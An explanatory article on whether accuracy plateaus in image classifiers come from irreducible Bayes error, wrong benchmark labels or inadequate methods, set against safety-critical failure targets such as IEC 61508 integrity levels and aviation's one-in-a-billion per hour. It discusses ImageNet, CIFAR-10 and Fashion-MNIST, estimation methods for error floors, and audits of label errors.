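# Reliability ceilings in machine-learning classifiers: fundamental limit or shortage of data and methods

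## The gap between classifier accuracy and safety requirements

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of classes. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples. Training adjusts the millions or billions of numerical parameters in a neural network until its outputs match the labels on most of the examples. Carmakers use classifiers to tell pedestrians from lamp posts, and hospitals use them to read scans. On many tasks, accuracy rose steeply and then began to flatten at error rates that would be unacceptable in a brake or a flight control. A "reliability ceiling" is an accuracy level that successive classifiers approach but do not pass, whatever the cause.

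The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines learned components in systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. Its committee of engineers and computer scientists wrote that the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, the field's standard test, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems that include an algorithm is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The ImageNet error rate is 30 million times higher, and the committee held that "existing ML methods alone" cannot bridge the gap. The report's first chapter repeats the comparison with an ImageNet error of 5 percent and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". This second claim is stronger because it covers learning from data in general, whereas the first leaves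 room for better methods. Choosing between them requires knowing first whether the two error rates measure comparable things, and then what the remaining errors consist of.

### ImageNet and its two scores

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, filed under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made it famous. The organisers picked 1,000 classes, supplied 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, and withheld the test labels. The photographs came from Flickr and image search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the class in question. Each image has one label, even if it shows several things, and some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds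 of dog.

Researchers score a classifier on these images in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among its five most confident guesses. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) notes that top-5 was the competition's main criterion. *Ristretto* (2016) gives the usual reason for preferring it, which is that some classes are so fine-grained that people struggle to tell them apart. Another reason is that each image has only one label. If a photograph of a desk is labelled "mouse", a classifier that answers "keyboard" may have made no mistake.

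The National Academies committee took its 97.0 percent figure from a Google paper, *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). *EfficientNet* reports 84.3 percent top-1 accuracy and 97.0 percent top-5 accuracy for its largest network, EfficientNet-B7. (Google's own summary of the paper gives 84.4 and 97.1.) The committee quoted the more lenient top-5 score without naming the measure. The network's first choice is wrong on 15.7 percent of images, nearly one in six. Elsewhere the committee says deep learning cut the ImageNet error from 26 percent to less than 3 percent, again without naming the measure. Those must also be top-5 errors, since top-1 errors are still several times larger.

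Neither top-5 nor top-1 accuracy measures how dangerous a classifier's errors are. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five highest-ranked guesses, so it is little use for a machine that must act on one guess, such as a car deciding whether to brake. Top-1 accuracy counts all errors equally, so confusing two breeds of terrier lowers the score as much as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich.

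The figure the committee called today's best also dates from 2019. By 2024, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) put the top-5 accuracy of leading classifiers at about 99 percent. In February 2026, *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0 percent top-1 accuracy with a network trained only on the competition's own images. The same month, *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) used far larger outside collections to reach 89.3 percent, the record for linear probing, a test in which researchers freeze a trained network and fit only a simple linear classifier to its outputs. Progress has continued at a modest pace. Setting aside the differences in method, the share of wrong first choices fell from 15.7 to 10.7 percent in seven years.

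Tan and Le's results also show what a ceiling looks like in practice, with accuracy gains shrinking as computation grows. From their smallest network to their largest, the computation per image grew almost a hundredfold, from 0.39 to 37 billion operations, and top-1 accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points. The last doubling, from 19 to 37 billion, added only 0.3 points.

Correcting the 97 percent accuracy figure barely changes the committee's conclusion. Cutting the error rate from 3 percent to 1 percent is a threefold improvement, while the requirement is a 30-million-fold improvement. The required error rate is more open to question than the accuracy figure.

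### Errors per image and failures per hour

The 97.0 percent accuracy is measured per image, whereas the one-in-a-billion target in aviation is measured per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance for US aircraft certification, sorts failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic one, which normally means the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. A hazardous one may reach 10⁻⁷, and a major one 10⁻⁵. These probabilities apply to the failure of an aircraft function, however many decisions the aircraft's computers make in an hour. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, so a design that depends entirely on one component is unacceptable.

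The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from dividing an overall safety target among individual failure conditions. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target is less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause deaths, so each is allotted 10⁻⁹.

Outside aviation the common reference is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, and the one the committee cites in its first chapter. It grades requirements by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) defines such a level as "a target probability of dangerous failure of a defined safety function". The standard uses two units. A function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, has a limit per use;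 one that acts often or all the time has a limit per hour. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, puts the dividing line at one use a year. Goldman and Tsotsos list the upper limits:

| Level | Rarely used function: failures per use | Frequent or continuous function: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |

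The columns are equivalent at the dividing line, although their figures differ by four orders of magnitude. A year has roughly 10⁴ hours, so a function that is used once a year and fails once in 10⁴ uses fails once in 10⁸ hours. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* expresses this rate as one failure in 10,000 years.

Read against this table, the committee's 10⁻⁹ is the far end of the strictest level, and only in the hourly column. The per-use column is much kinder. An error rate of 3 percent fits inside SIL 1, which allows one failure in ten uses, and it misses SIL 4 by a factor of 300. (These are the numerical limits alone. The standard also makes demands on how engineers develop and check a system, and a learned component may fail those for other reasons.)

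A classifier behind a car's camera is in constant use, though, so the hourly column applies and has to be converted to a rate per request. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes dividing the permitted failures per hour by the number of requests per hour. If the camera delivers ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, SIL 4 permits 10⁻⁸ / 36,000, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³, failures per image. A classifier with a 3 percent error rate exceeds that limit by a factor of around 100 billion.

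This is too strict, since it treats every wrong label as a dangerous failure. A fuller account has three factors:

dangerous failures per hour = images per hour × error rate per image × share of errors that lead to danger

At 36,000 images an hour and a 3 percent error rate, the classifier produces 1,080 wrong labels an hour. The car could still meet SIL 4 if fewer than one wrong label in 100 billion led to danger. That share depends more on the car than on the classifier, because many wrong labels concern objects that do not matter and, as Goldman and Tsotsos acknowledge, other subsystems may catch an error before it does harm. How far engineers can build a safe system from fallible parts is a separate, large subject.

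The share can also be worse than a frame-by-frame count suggests, because errors come in runs. If poor light hides a pedestrian in one image, it probably hides the same pedestrian in the next. In 2018 an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies committee, the perception system kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the braking came late. The failure would be hard to trace to a single image.

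*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the risk is high. A classifier's average accuracy on photographs from the web, for example, gives no estimate of its accuracy at dusk outside a school.

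The committee is right that there is a gap, but the figure of 30 million deserves little weight. A 3 percent error falls short of the strictest level by a factor of 300 or of 100 billion, depending on the unit, and the true shortfall for a given vehicle depends on facts about it that no benchmark includes.

### What a classifier's error is made of

How far a classifier's error rate could fall is a separate question from how far it must fall to meet safety requirements. The lowest achievable rate depends on the components of the error, the first of which no classifier can avoid.

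Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels, using only those inputs. For example, a camera might sometimes record a dark upright smudge at the roadside that is a person 70 percent of the time and a post 30 percent of the time, with nothing in the pixels to distinguish them. The best possible classifier would label every smudge a person and be wrong in 30 percent of these cases. If smudges make up 1 percent of all images and everything else is clear, the Bayes error is 0.3 percent. In general, it is the average, over all inputs, of one minus the probability of the most likely class given that input. Nobody knows those probabilities for real photographs, so estimates of Bayes error are hard to make and to trust. Adding a radar that tells people from posts would change the inputs and therefore the Bayes error.

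A classifier's error beyond this minimum is called excess error, and it has three sources. The model may be too simple to express the best rule with any setting of its parameters. There may be too few examples, so that the rule that fits them best differs from the best rule the model could express. Training may also stop at parameters that fit the examples less well than others would. The National Academies committee observes that training rarely brings the error measure to zero even on the training data, and that a network that reaches zero still has no guaranteed accuracy on new images. Statistical theory offers bounds on the error on new data, but their assumptions fail in practice.

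Label error and distribution shift also make benchmark scores a less reliable guide to how often a classifier will fail in use. Label error means that the recorded answer is wrong, incomplete or undefined, so the test counts a good answer as a mistake or, less often, a mistake as a good answer. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Later researchers have reason to revisit that rate, but even one wrong label in 300 is too many for the test to measure an error rate of one in a million. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a classifier was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. It can cause errors that the benchmark score does not reflect. The National Academies committee reports that models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another, and that systems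 that diagnose pneumonia or retinal disease do poorly on data from other hospitals. Even a slight shift can lower accuracy. Goldman and Tsotsos point to ImageNet classifiers that performed much worse on new test images, even though these were collected using the original procedure.

| Part of the error | What could reduce it |
|---|---|
| Bayes error | Nothing that keeps the same inputs; more or better sensors change the problem |
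| Too simple a model | Larger or better-designed models |
| Too little data | More examples, or better-chosen ones |
| Imperfect training | Better training procedures, more computation |
| Wrong test labels | Correcting the labels, which leaves the classifier as it was |
| Distribution shift | Data from the actual conditions of use, or a narrower range of conditions; more of the same data helps little |

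Better data or methods could in principle remove the second, third and fourth parts entirely. But a benchmark reports only the total error, such as 15.7 percent, without showing how much each part contributes. A flattening curve is compatible with any entry in the table.

Tan and Le's experiments show how a limit of the method can look like a limit of the task. When they increased only a network's depth, width, or image resolution, accuracy levelled off soon after 80 percent. Increasing all three together gave higher accuracy for the same amount of computation. At about 1.8 billion operations per image, the three networks scaled in only one way scored between 78.9 and 79.1 percent, while the network scaled in all three scored 81.1 percent. However, higher-resolution images carry more information, so part of the gain may have come from a lower Bayes error rather than a better method.

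The National Academies committee also gives more than one cause. It writes that learned components have significant error rates "both because of incomplete sensing of the environment", with hidden objects as the example, "and because of their inherently statistical nature". Errors from incomplete sensing are Bayes error. The statistical nature of learning accounts for most of the other errors in the table, including some that more data would reduce. In the same finding, the committee faults current components for discounting rare events and calls for a redesign that would keep accuracy at verified levels throughout the operating domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. That request makes more sense if only existing methods fall short than if the gap is impossible to close.

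There are four main explanations for the ceiling. The inputs may not contain enough information to determine the correct label, in which case classifiers are approaching the Bayes error, the lowest error rate possible with those inputs. The test labels may be wrong, which would limit measured accuracy even for a perfect classifier. Data and methods may still be inadequate, in which case error rates will keep falling as they improve. Or the remaining errors may come from the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common, some of which will be missing from any sample, however large.

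## The view that the inputs do not settle the answer

Some errors occur because the input does not contain enough information to determine the correct label. If a person and a post can leave the same dark smudge in a photograph, a larger network trained on a million more photographs will still confuse them. On this view, most of the remaining errors on well-studied tasks are of this kind, so the task itself limits how reliable any classifier can be.

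A theorem supports this view, which also fits everyday experience of which tasks are hard. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) contrast handwritten digits, where one network mislabeled only 0.21 percent of a standard test set, with medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the right label. A program that learns from experts' labels is unlikely to reach near-perfect accuracy if those experts cannot agree about the same image.

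Building bigger models does not fix errors of this kind. Franco, Febres and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Misclassification*, trained several classifiers on a toy problem with a single input, a number between 0 and 1, where the probability of the first class equals that number. The best possible accuracy is 75 percent. Their large neural network and their unconstrained random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) did worse than smaller versions of the same models, even with plenty of data. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figures might keep adding capacity even though accuracy could not improve any further.

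Practitioners met the same limit long before deep learning. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang (1994), in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, argued that random errors and gaps in a database limit the accuracy of every classifier trained on it and then applied to it. They proposed a way to estimate that limit and tried it on predicting failures in telecommunication paths. If the records omit the cause of a fault, a classifier cannot learn it from them.

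### Why no classifier can beat the Bayes error

Suppose a classifier receives an input x and answers with class k. That answer is right with probability P(k | x), the share of inputs identical to x that really belong to class k, so it is wrong with probability 1 − P(k | x). The classifier has no control over these probabilities. It can only choose k, and the best choice is the most probable class. Averaging over all inputs gives the formula:

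Bayes error = average over x of (1 − the largest P(k | x))

A classifier could get below this average only by improving on the best choice for at least one input, which is impossible. Choosing at random between classes does not help, because the resulting error is a weighted average of the errors from the separate choices. With two classes, the expression in brackets is the smaller of the two probabilities. The proof does not depend on the training data or the type of model, and even a classifier given the exact probabilities would make these errors.

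Suppose a sensor gives one reading per object, and pedestrians and posts are equally common. Readings average +1 for pedestrians and −1 for posts, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An object with a reading of 0.5 has a 73 percent chance of being a pedestrian. The best rule is to answer "pedestrian" whenever the reading is above zero and "post" otherwise. It fails when noise shifts a reading more than one standard deviation from its average toward the other group's, so the lowest possible error rate is 15.9 percent.

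If the sensor averages several independent readings of each object, only the inputs change. The average of n readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the dividing line at zero is now √n standard deviations away. Four readings reduce the lowest possible error to 2.3 percent, nine to 0.13 percent, and thirty-six to about one in a billion, the baseline that the National Academies committee cites for safety-critical systems.

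The floor therefore depends on the chosen inputs, and better sensing lowers it. How fast it falls depends on how independent the readings are. If a quarter of the variance comes from something that affects every reading alike, such as fog, the floor never drops below 2.3 percent, however many readings the sensor takes. Processing the readings more cleverly cannot lower the floor either, because any calculation on x uses only the information in x. Discarding information, for instance by shrinking a photograph, can raise the floor or leave it unchanged.

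### Estimating the floor from labelled examples

A dataset does not reveal P(k | x). It normally contains each photograph once, with one label, so it does not show how often the answer might have been different.

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found a way round this with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. With unlimited data, that example is practically identical to the new input, so its label is an independent draw from the same probabilities. If there are two classes and r is the smaller of their probabilities at that point, the best classifier errs with probability r. The nearest-neighbour classifier errs when the two labels differ, which has probability 2r(1 − r). This is at least r and at most 2r, so measuring the nearest-neighbour classifier's error gives a range for the lowest achievable error rate.

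Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, give the bound for any number of classes C, where R is the nearest-neighbour error with unlimited data:

R ≥ Bayes error ≥ R / (1 + √(1 − C·R / (C − 1)))

In the single-reading sensor example, R is 22.5 percent. The bound therefore places the floor between 12.9 and 22.5 percent, and the true value is 15.9 percent. This range is useful for rough planning but much too wide for a safety case.

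Renggli and colleagues built the bound into a tool called Snoopy, which takes a dataset and a target accuracy and reports whether the target is realistic. Raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity, so the tool first passes the data through a collection of pretrained networks and computes an estimate from each output. It keeps the lowest estimate because a transformation can raise the lowest achievable error by losing information, but cannot reduce it. The researchers warn that the tool's answer may be wrong, since the bound assumes unlimited data and can be loose.

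Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, replaced the real images with generated ones whose probabilities they could calculate. They used normalizing flows, generative models that turn random numbers into images by a reversible transformation. Such a transformation loses no information, so the images have the same Bayes error as the much simpler random numbers they were made from. Researchers can then compare a classifier's error with a known Bayes error. That value applies only to the generated images, and the Bayes error for real photographs may be higher or lower.

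Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested methods that estimate the error floor from examples. They generated two-class data from distributions they had chosen, so they knew the true floor. They ran at least 2,500 simulations for each combination of distribution, number of features (the separate measurements that make up an input) and sample size. They set a modest target, that 95 percent of the estimates should fall within a range less than 5 percentage points wide. Methods based on nearest neighbours did best overall. Even so, their guideline is at least 1,000 examples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. In one test with ten features, a method that estimates the density of each class from its examples was typically off by almost 29 percentage points. No method met all their criteria.

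A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. Comparing it with these simulations is a little unfair, because every simulated feature helped to separate the classes, while many pixels in a photograph are redundant and a pretrained network can compress them. The larger problem is that an estimate with a range of almost 5 points cannot distinguish a floor of 1 percent from a floor of one in a billion.

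Franco and colleagues ran into a different difficulty because their estimate depends on how close examples must be to count as neighbours. They define the "classificability" of a problem as an upper limit on accuracy, which they derive from the entropy (a measure of disorder) of the classes around each example. The logarithms in their estimation formula cancel, leaving the Bayes formula with shares of neighbours in place of probabilities. The formula finds the share of each point's neighbours that belong to the most common class among them, then averages these shares. If the neighbourhood is too small, each example has no neighbours from other classes and the estimated limit rises to 100 percent. If it covers the whole dataset, the estimate falls to the share of the most common class.

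The estimate came close to the accuracy of the best classifier on most of the real datasets, but on several, classifiers beat the supposed limit. One was Car Evaluation, a small dataset that rates cars on six attributes such as price and safety. A fixed rule determines every rating, and a tiny decision tree can learn it, so the lowest possible error is zero. The estimate put the limit well below the accuracy that the classifiers achieved, because the dataset has too few examples of each combination of attributes and the calculation used neighbours with different ratings. The estimation method also set the limit too low for a set of handwritten digits, because ordinary measures of distance can place a 1 close to a 7.

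The same caution applies when many different classifiers level off at the same accuracy, which people often take as a sign of a floor on error. Franco and colleagues saw such agreement on artificial problems with many classes but declined to draw that conclusion, writing that it might only reflect "our ability to come up with better models".

### Asking many people about the same picture

Ishida and colleagues avoid the question of similarity between images altogether. If forty people out of fifty call a picture a cat and ten call it a dog, the shares 0.8 and 0.2 can stand in for the missing probabilities. Their method takes the smaller share for each picture and averages it:

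estimated floor = average over pictures of the smaller share

The calculation uses only the labels, not the pictures or a classifier, so the number of pixels no longer matters. It needs many labels per picture, because with a single label the smaller share is always zero, and with only a few the estimate comes out too low.

Ishida and colleagues used labels from CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. Around 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cat, frog, ship and truck. The method handles two classes, so Ishida and colleagues merged the ten into two groups in four ways, one of them roughly animals against vehicles. They also collected about 67 labels per picture for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They applied the method to peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning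 conference, by converting reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance.

| Task | Estimated floor | Best classifier in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, tested on labels drawn from people's answers | 3.48% | ResNet-18, 3.85% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on labels drawn from people's answers | About equal to the classifier's error | Vision Transformer, equal or slightly higher |
| CIFAR-10, tested on the original labels | Higher than the classifier's error in all four groupings | Vision Transformer, as low as 0.05% |
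| Acceptance of ICLR papers, 2017 to 2023 | 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year | None |

The Fashion-MNIST and ICLR figures seem to support the view that classifiers have little left to gain. But on the original CIFAR-10 labels, the Vision Transformer, a widely used type of image network, made fewer errors than the supposed minimum.

### When a classifier beats the floor

A small test set can make a classifier look better than it is by chance. When Wheat and colleagues ran the best possible classifier on 1,000 examples per class, its measured error fell up to about two points above or below the true floor. Ishida and colleagues suspected instead that the network had in effect seen the test, since about 3 percent of CIFAR-10's test images have duplicates or near-duplicates among the training images. They repeated the comparison with the duplicates replaced, and again with a fresh test set.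 The network's error rose, especially on the fresh set, but it stayed below the estimated floor.

Their explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the web for a term such as "frog", shrank the pictures they found, and asked people to remove the mistakes. The annotators for CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken pictures and had to choose among ten classes. They were often unsure of pictures whose original labels came from searches that returned the full-size versions. The two sets of labels therefore have different probabilities, and so different floors.

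To make the comparison fair, Ishida and colleagues drew new test labels at random from the people's answers. If 80 percent of people call a picture an animal, a classifier that always answers "animal" is then marked wrong on that picture 20 percent of the time. On these labels the Vision Transformer's error was equal to the floor or slightly above it, and they concluded that it had reached the Bayes error of CIFAR-10H or was about to. That is correct but less impressive than it sounds, because any classifier that gives the majority answer for every picture has an error exactly equal to this floor by construction. The result shows that the network's answers match the majority's, but it leaves open whether the pictures settle the answer.

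Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, took up the contradiction. They compare the floor with a Vision Transformer error of 0.05 percent, or five pictures in 10,000, for telling animals from everything else. (The two papers do not quite agree on the grouping: the earlier one lists birds with the vehicles.) Their correction keeps the order of people's answers and discards the sizes. It has three steps:

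1. Sort the pictures by the share of people who answered "animal".
2. Fit a probability to each picture from the original CIFAR-10 labels, as closely as possible, on the condition that the probability never falls as that share rises.
3. Average the smaller of the two fitted probabilities over all the pictures, as before.

This works if people are right about which pictures are more likely to show an animal, even if they are far too unsure overall. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were much more reasonable. But the result depends on the fitting method. On Fashion-MNIST, an alternative method that sorts the pictures into 25 bins again gave a floor well above the error of a trained network. Ushio and colleagues also show that matching the average frequencies is not enough to make the estimate accurate. If two equally common classes never overlap, a constant answer of "50 percent" matches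 the frequencies perfectly but gives an estimated floor of 50 percent, when the true floor is zero.

The corrected estimates are still coarse compared with the errors they are used to judge. Researchers can test an estimator by replacing known fractions of the labels at random, which raises the error floor by a calculable amount. In such a test on CIFAR-10, the corrected method's estimates fell outside the possible range by 0.3 percentage points on average, six times the Vision Transformer's error. Even if the shares were exact probabilities, the original method's general guarantee for 10,000 pictures would be accuracy only to within about 0.7 points, with 95 percent confidence.

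On this benchmark, the classifier is better evidence about the floor than the estimators are. No classifier's long-run error can be below the floor, so an error of 0.05 percent means the floor is at most roughly that high, allowing for chance in so small a count. A classifier's error can show that a floor is low, but never that it is high. An upper limit of 0.05 percent is still 500,000 times one in a billion, so the true floor could be zero, or it could be high enough to rule out the use of single pictures in any safety-critical role.

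### Ambiguity or carelessness

Estimates based on people's answers assume that people disagree because the picture is unclear, but some may disagree because they were not paying attention. For Fashion-MNIST, Ishida and colleagues paid online workers 6 or 8 cents to label ten pictures, and threw out answers that took less than 30 seconds. This filter was lenient, since the researchers had needed 45 seconds even when they skipped the instructions. If every picture were clear and each worker chose the wrong group 3.5 percent of the time, the method would still give an error floor of about 3.5 percent, which is the figure it gave.

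One way to tell ambiguity from carelessness is to check whether the mistakes cluster on certain pictures, which suggests ambiguity, or are scattered, which suggests carelessness. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses CIFAR-10-N, which adds three human labels to each CIFAR-10 picture. In one of the three sets of labels, about 17 percent differ from the original. If a wrong label is chosen wherever any of the three people gave one, the figure rises to about 40 percent.

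Those two figures allow a rough test, if the other two sets have similar error rates. If each label had a 17 percent chance of being a careless mistake, whatever the picture, 43 percent of pictures would have at least one wrong label (1 − 0.83³). If all the mistakes instead came from ambiguous pictures on which people guessed between two classes, those pictures would make up 34 percent of the total, and only about 30 percent of all pictures would have at least one wrong label. The actual figure of 40 percent is closer to what carelessness would produce, with some pictures harder than others.

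Ranjan and colleagues' training runs support the same conclusion. They trained a network on the version with 40 percent wrong labels and averaged its parameters over training. During the part of training they highlight, the averaging reduced the network's errors on correctly labelled training pictures and increased its disagreement with the wrong labels. The network had apparently learned patterns that contradicted many of the labels it was trained on, which would be hard to explain if the pictures were ambiguous.

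Ushio and colleagues' correction handles the simplest kind of carelessness, in which everyone makes mistakes equally often on every picture. Such mistakes move the shares towards the middle but keep them in the same order, which is all the correction uses. The correction works less well when mistakes are more common on some pictures than on others, because they can then change the order.

Agreement can also mislead. If fifty people look at the roadside smudge, which is a person 70 percent of the time, and all fifty answer "person", the estimated error floor for that picture is zero, even though the answer is wrong in 30 percent of such cases. The answers only measure how the picture looks to people. A carmaker needs to know how often such a picture really shows a person, and can find out only by checking what was there.

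### Whether uncertainty divides into two kinds

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains no matter how much data we collect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and shrinks with more data. People who think classifiers have reached a fundamental limit are claiming that the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

Critics of the division object that the same uncertainty can change from one kind to the other. Franco and colleagues use a coin toss as their example of something no model can predict, but high-speed footage of the coin leaving the thumb might well allow a prediction better than even odds. Similarly, the 15.9 percent error rate in the sensor example is irreducible with one reading but mostly avoidable with four.

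The usual defence is that the division becomes exact once someone fixes the inputs and the population of cases, with the Bayes error as one part and the excess error as the other. This defence succeeds, but it makes what counts as "irreducible" depend on a design decision. No classifier that sees one image from one camera can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Images taken half a second later may show a foot, so a classifier that uses the whole sequence has a different minimum error.

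Ranjan and colleagues list three reasons why a label may not follow from the input: the outcome is random, the input leaves out something relevant, or the annotator made a mistake. All three enter P(k | x) in the same way, so an estimate of the Bayes error does not separate them. Better sensing supplies missing information and more careful labelling removes mistakes, but neither reduces randomness in the outcome. There seems to be little such randomness in whether an object already standing in the road is a person.

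Finite data make the distinction even harder to draw. A classifier may give two classes equal probability because the input is ambiguous or because the training data included too few similar examples. The Car Evaluation estimate was wrong because a shortage of examples looked like an overlap between classes.

The best network in the National Academies committee's comparison gets 15.7 percent of its first choices wrong on ImageNet, but nobody can yet say how much of that error is irreducible, because the lowest possible error rate for the dataset is not well defined. Ishida and colleagues left ImageNet out because many of its pictures show several things and so have several correct labels, while the Bayes error assumes that each input has one. They note that estimating the best possible performance there would require a different concept.

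## The view that the ceiling lies in the labels

Each ImageNet test image has one accepted label, but many images have several correct labels, and some accepted labels are wrong. In either case, a classifier can answer correctly and be marked wrong, so scores may level off while classifiers keep improving.

Suppose a share w of the test labels is wrong at random. A perfect classifier then scores 1 − w, or 94 percent if 6 percent are wrong. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99 percent scores about 0.99 × 0.94, or 93.1 percent. Cutting its error rate from 1 percent to one in a billion would raise its score by less than one percentage point, so anyone who saw only the scores would think progress had stopped.

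Mistakes that follow a pattern can have the opposite effect. A classifier earns a mark whenever its answer matches the label, so:

measured accuracy = share of images where classifier and label are both right + share where both give the same wrong answer

With 1,000 classes and random mistakes, the second share is close to zero. But if annotators regularly mistook one snake species for another in both the training and test images, a network can learn the same mistake. It then outscores a network that can tell the two species apart. A score can therefore exceed 1 − w, but only if the classifier reproduces some of the wrong labels.

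### Where the wrong labels come from

Russakovsky and colleagues found one wrong label per 300 images in a sample of ImageNet's test set. Later audits have found many more. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers who voted on whether a picture showed a given class saw no alternative labels. Someone asked whether a school bus is a "passenger car" may well say yes, but would probably pick "school bus" if both were offered.

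In some classes, the pictures also don't match the class definition. WordNet, the source of the classes, defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat. The pictures in that class show striped domestic cats, South American wild cats and tigers, although tigers have a class of their own. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, on the "tiger cat" training images, and it classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers. The class "sunglass" should contain lenses for lighting fires, but its pictures show sunglasses, which also have their own class. In the validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers normally use for testing, every picture labelled "canoe" shows a kayak.

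### The audits of 2020 to 2022

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set. They took candidate labels from six networks. On a trial set of 256 images, these networks had together produced about 97 percent of the labels that five experts gave. Where all six networks' predictions matched the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five workers judged up to eight candidate labels side by side. An image could receive several labels, and the researchers dropped the 3,163 images that received none. Under their scoring, called ReaL, a classifier's first choice is right if it matches any of an image's labels.

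The original labels score only 90.0 percent on this measure. Two networks scored 90.5 percent, so by 2020 the best classifiers matched new human judgements slightly more often than the original labels did. Gains on the original labels had also become less meaningful. Each point gained on them came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

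Beyer and colleagues suspected that networks had learned how ImageNet's labels were chosen. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match the official label 30 percent of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71 percent of the time. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since a photograph found by searching for "desktop computer" probably has the computer as its subject, but guessing which object the searcher had in mind is a different skill from recognising what is in the picture.

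Nobody in the audit re-examined the images on which every network agreed with the old label, so any labelling mistake that all the networks had learned went uncorrected.

Wrong labels in the training images make the classifier itself worse. Beyer and colleagues removed the training images whose labels disagreed with a strong network's predictions, about 10 percent of the total, and changed the training method so that an image could have several labels. With both changes and long training, the ReaL accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, rose from 82.5 to 84.1 percent. Long training on the uncleaned labels lowered it from 82.5 to 81.6 percent.

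Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged examples where a trained network favoured a different class from the label, and five workers judged each one. If fewer than three of them saw the labelled object, the label counted as an error. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet, or 5.8 percent of the validation set. Confirmed errors made up 0.54 percent of the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.15 percent of the test set for MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digits. The view that the ceiling lies in the labels looks nearly right for digits, because 15 wrong labels in 10,000 could account for most of the 0.21 percent error rate that Ishida and colleagues cite for one network.

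These are minimum figures, since the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet that included unflagged images, they found so many problems that Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate to nearly 20 percent. In about half of those cases, the official label was correct but another label was too. If those cases are excluded, the experts' figures imply that around 9 percent of the labels are wrong.

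Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 networks on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. These results suggest that larger networks learn more of the labelling mistakes, though the way the researchers chose the images probably exaggerates the effect. They used a ResNet-50's predictions both to flag images and to suggest corrections, which favours networks that resemble it. On the whole validation set, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking.

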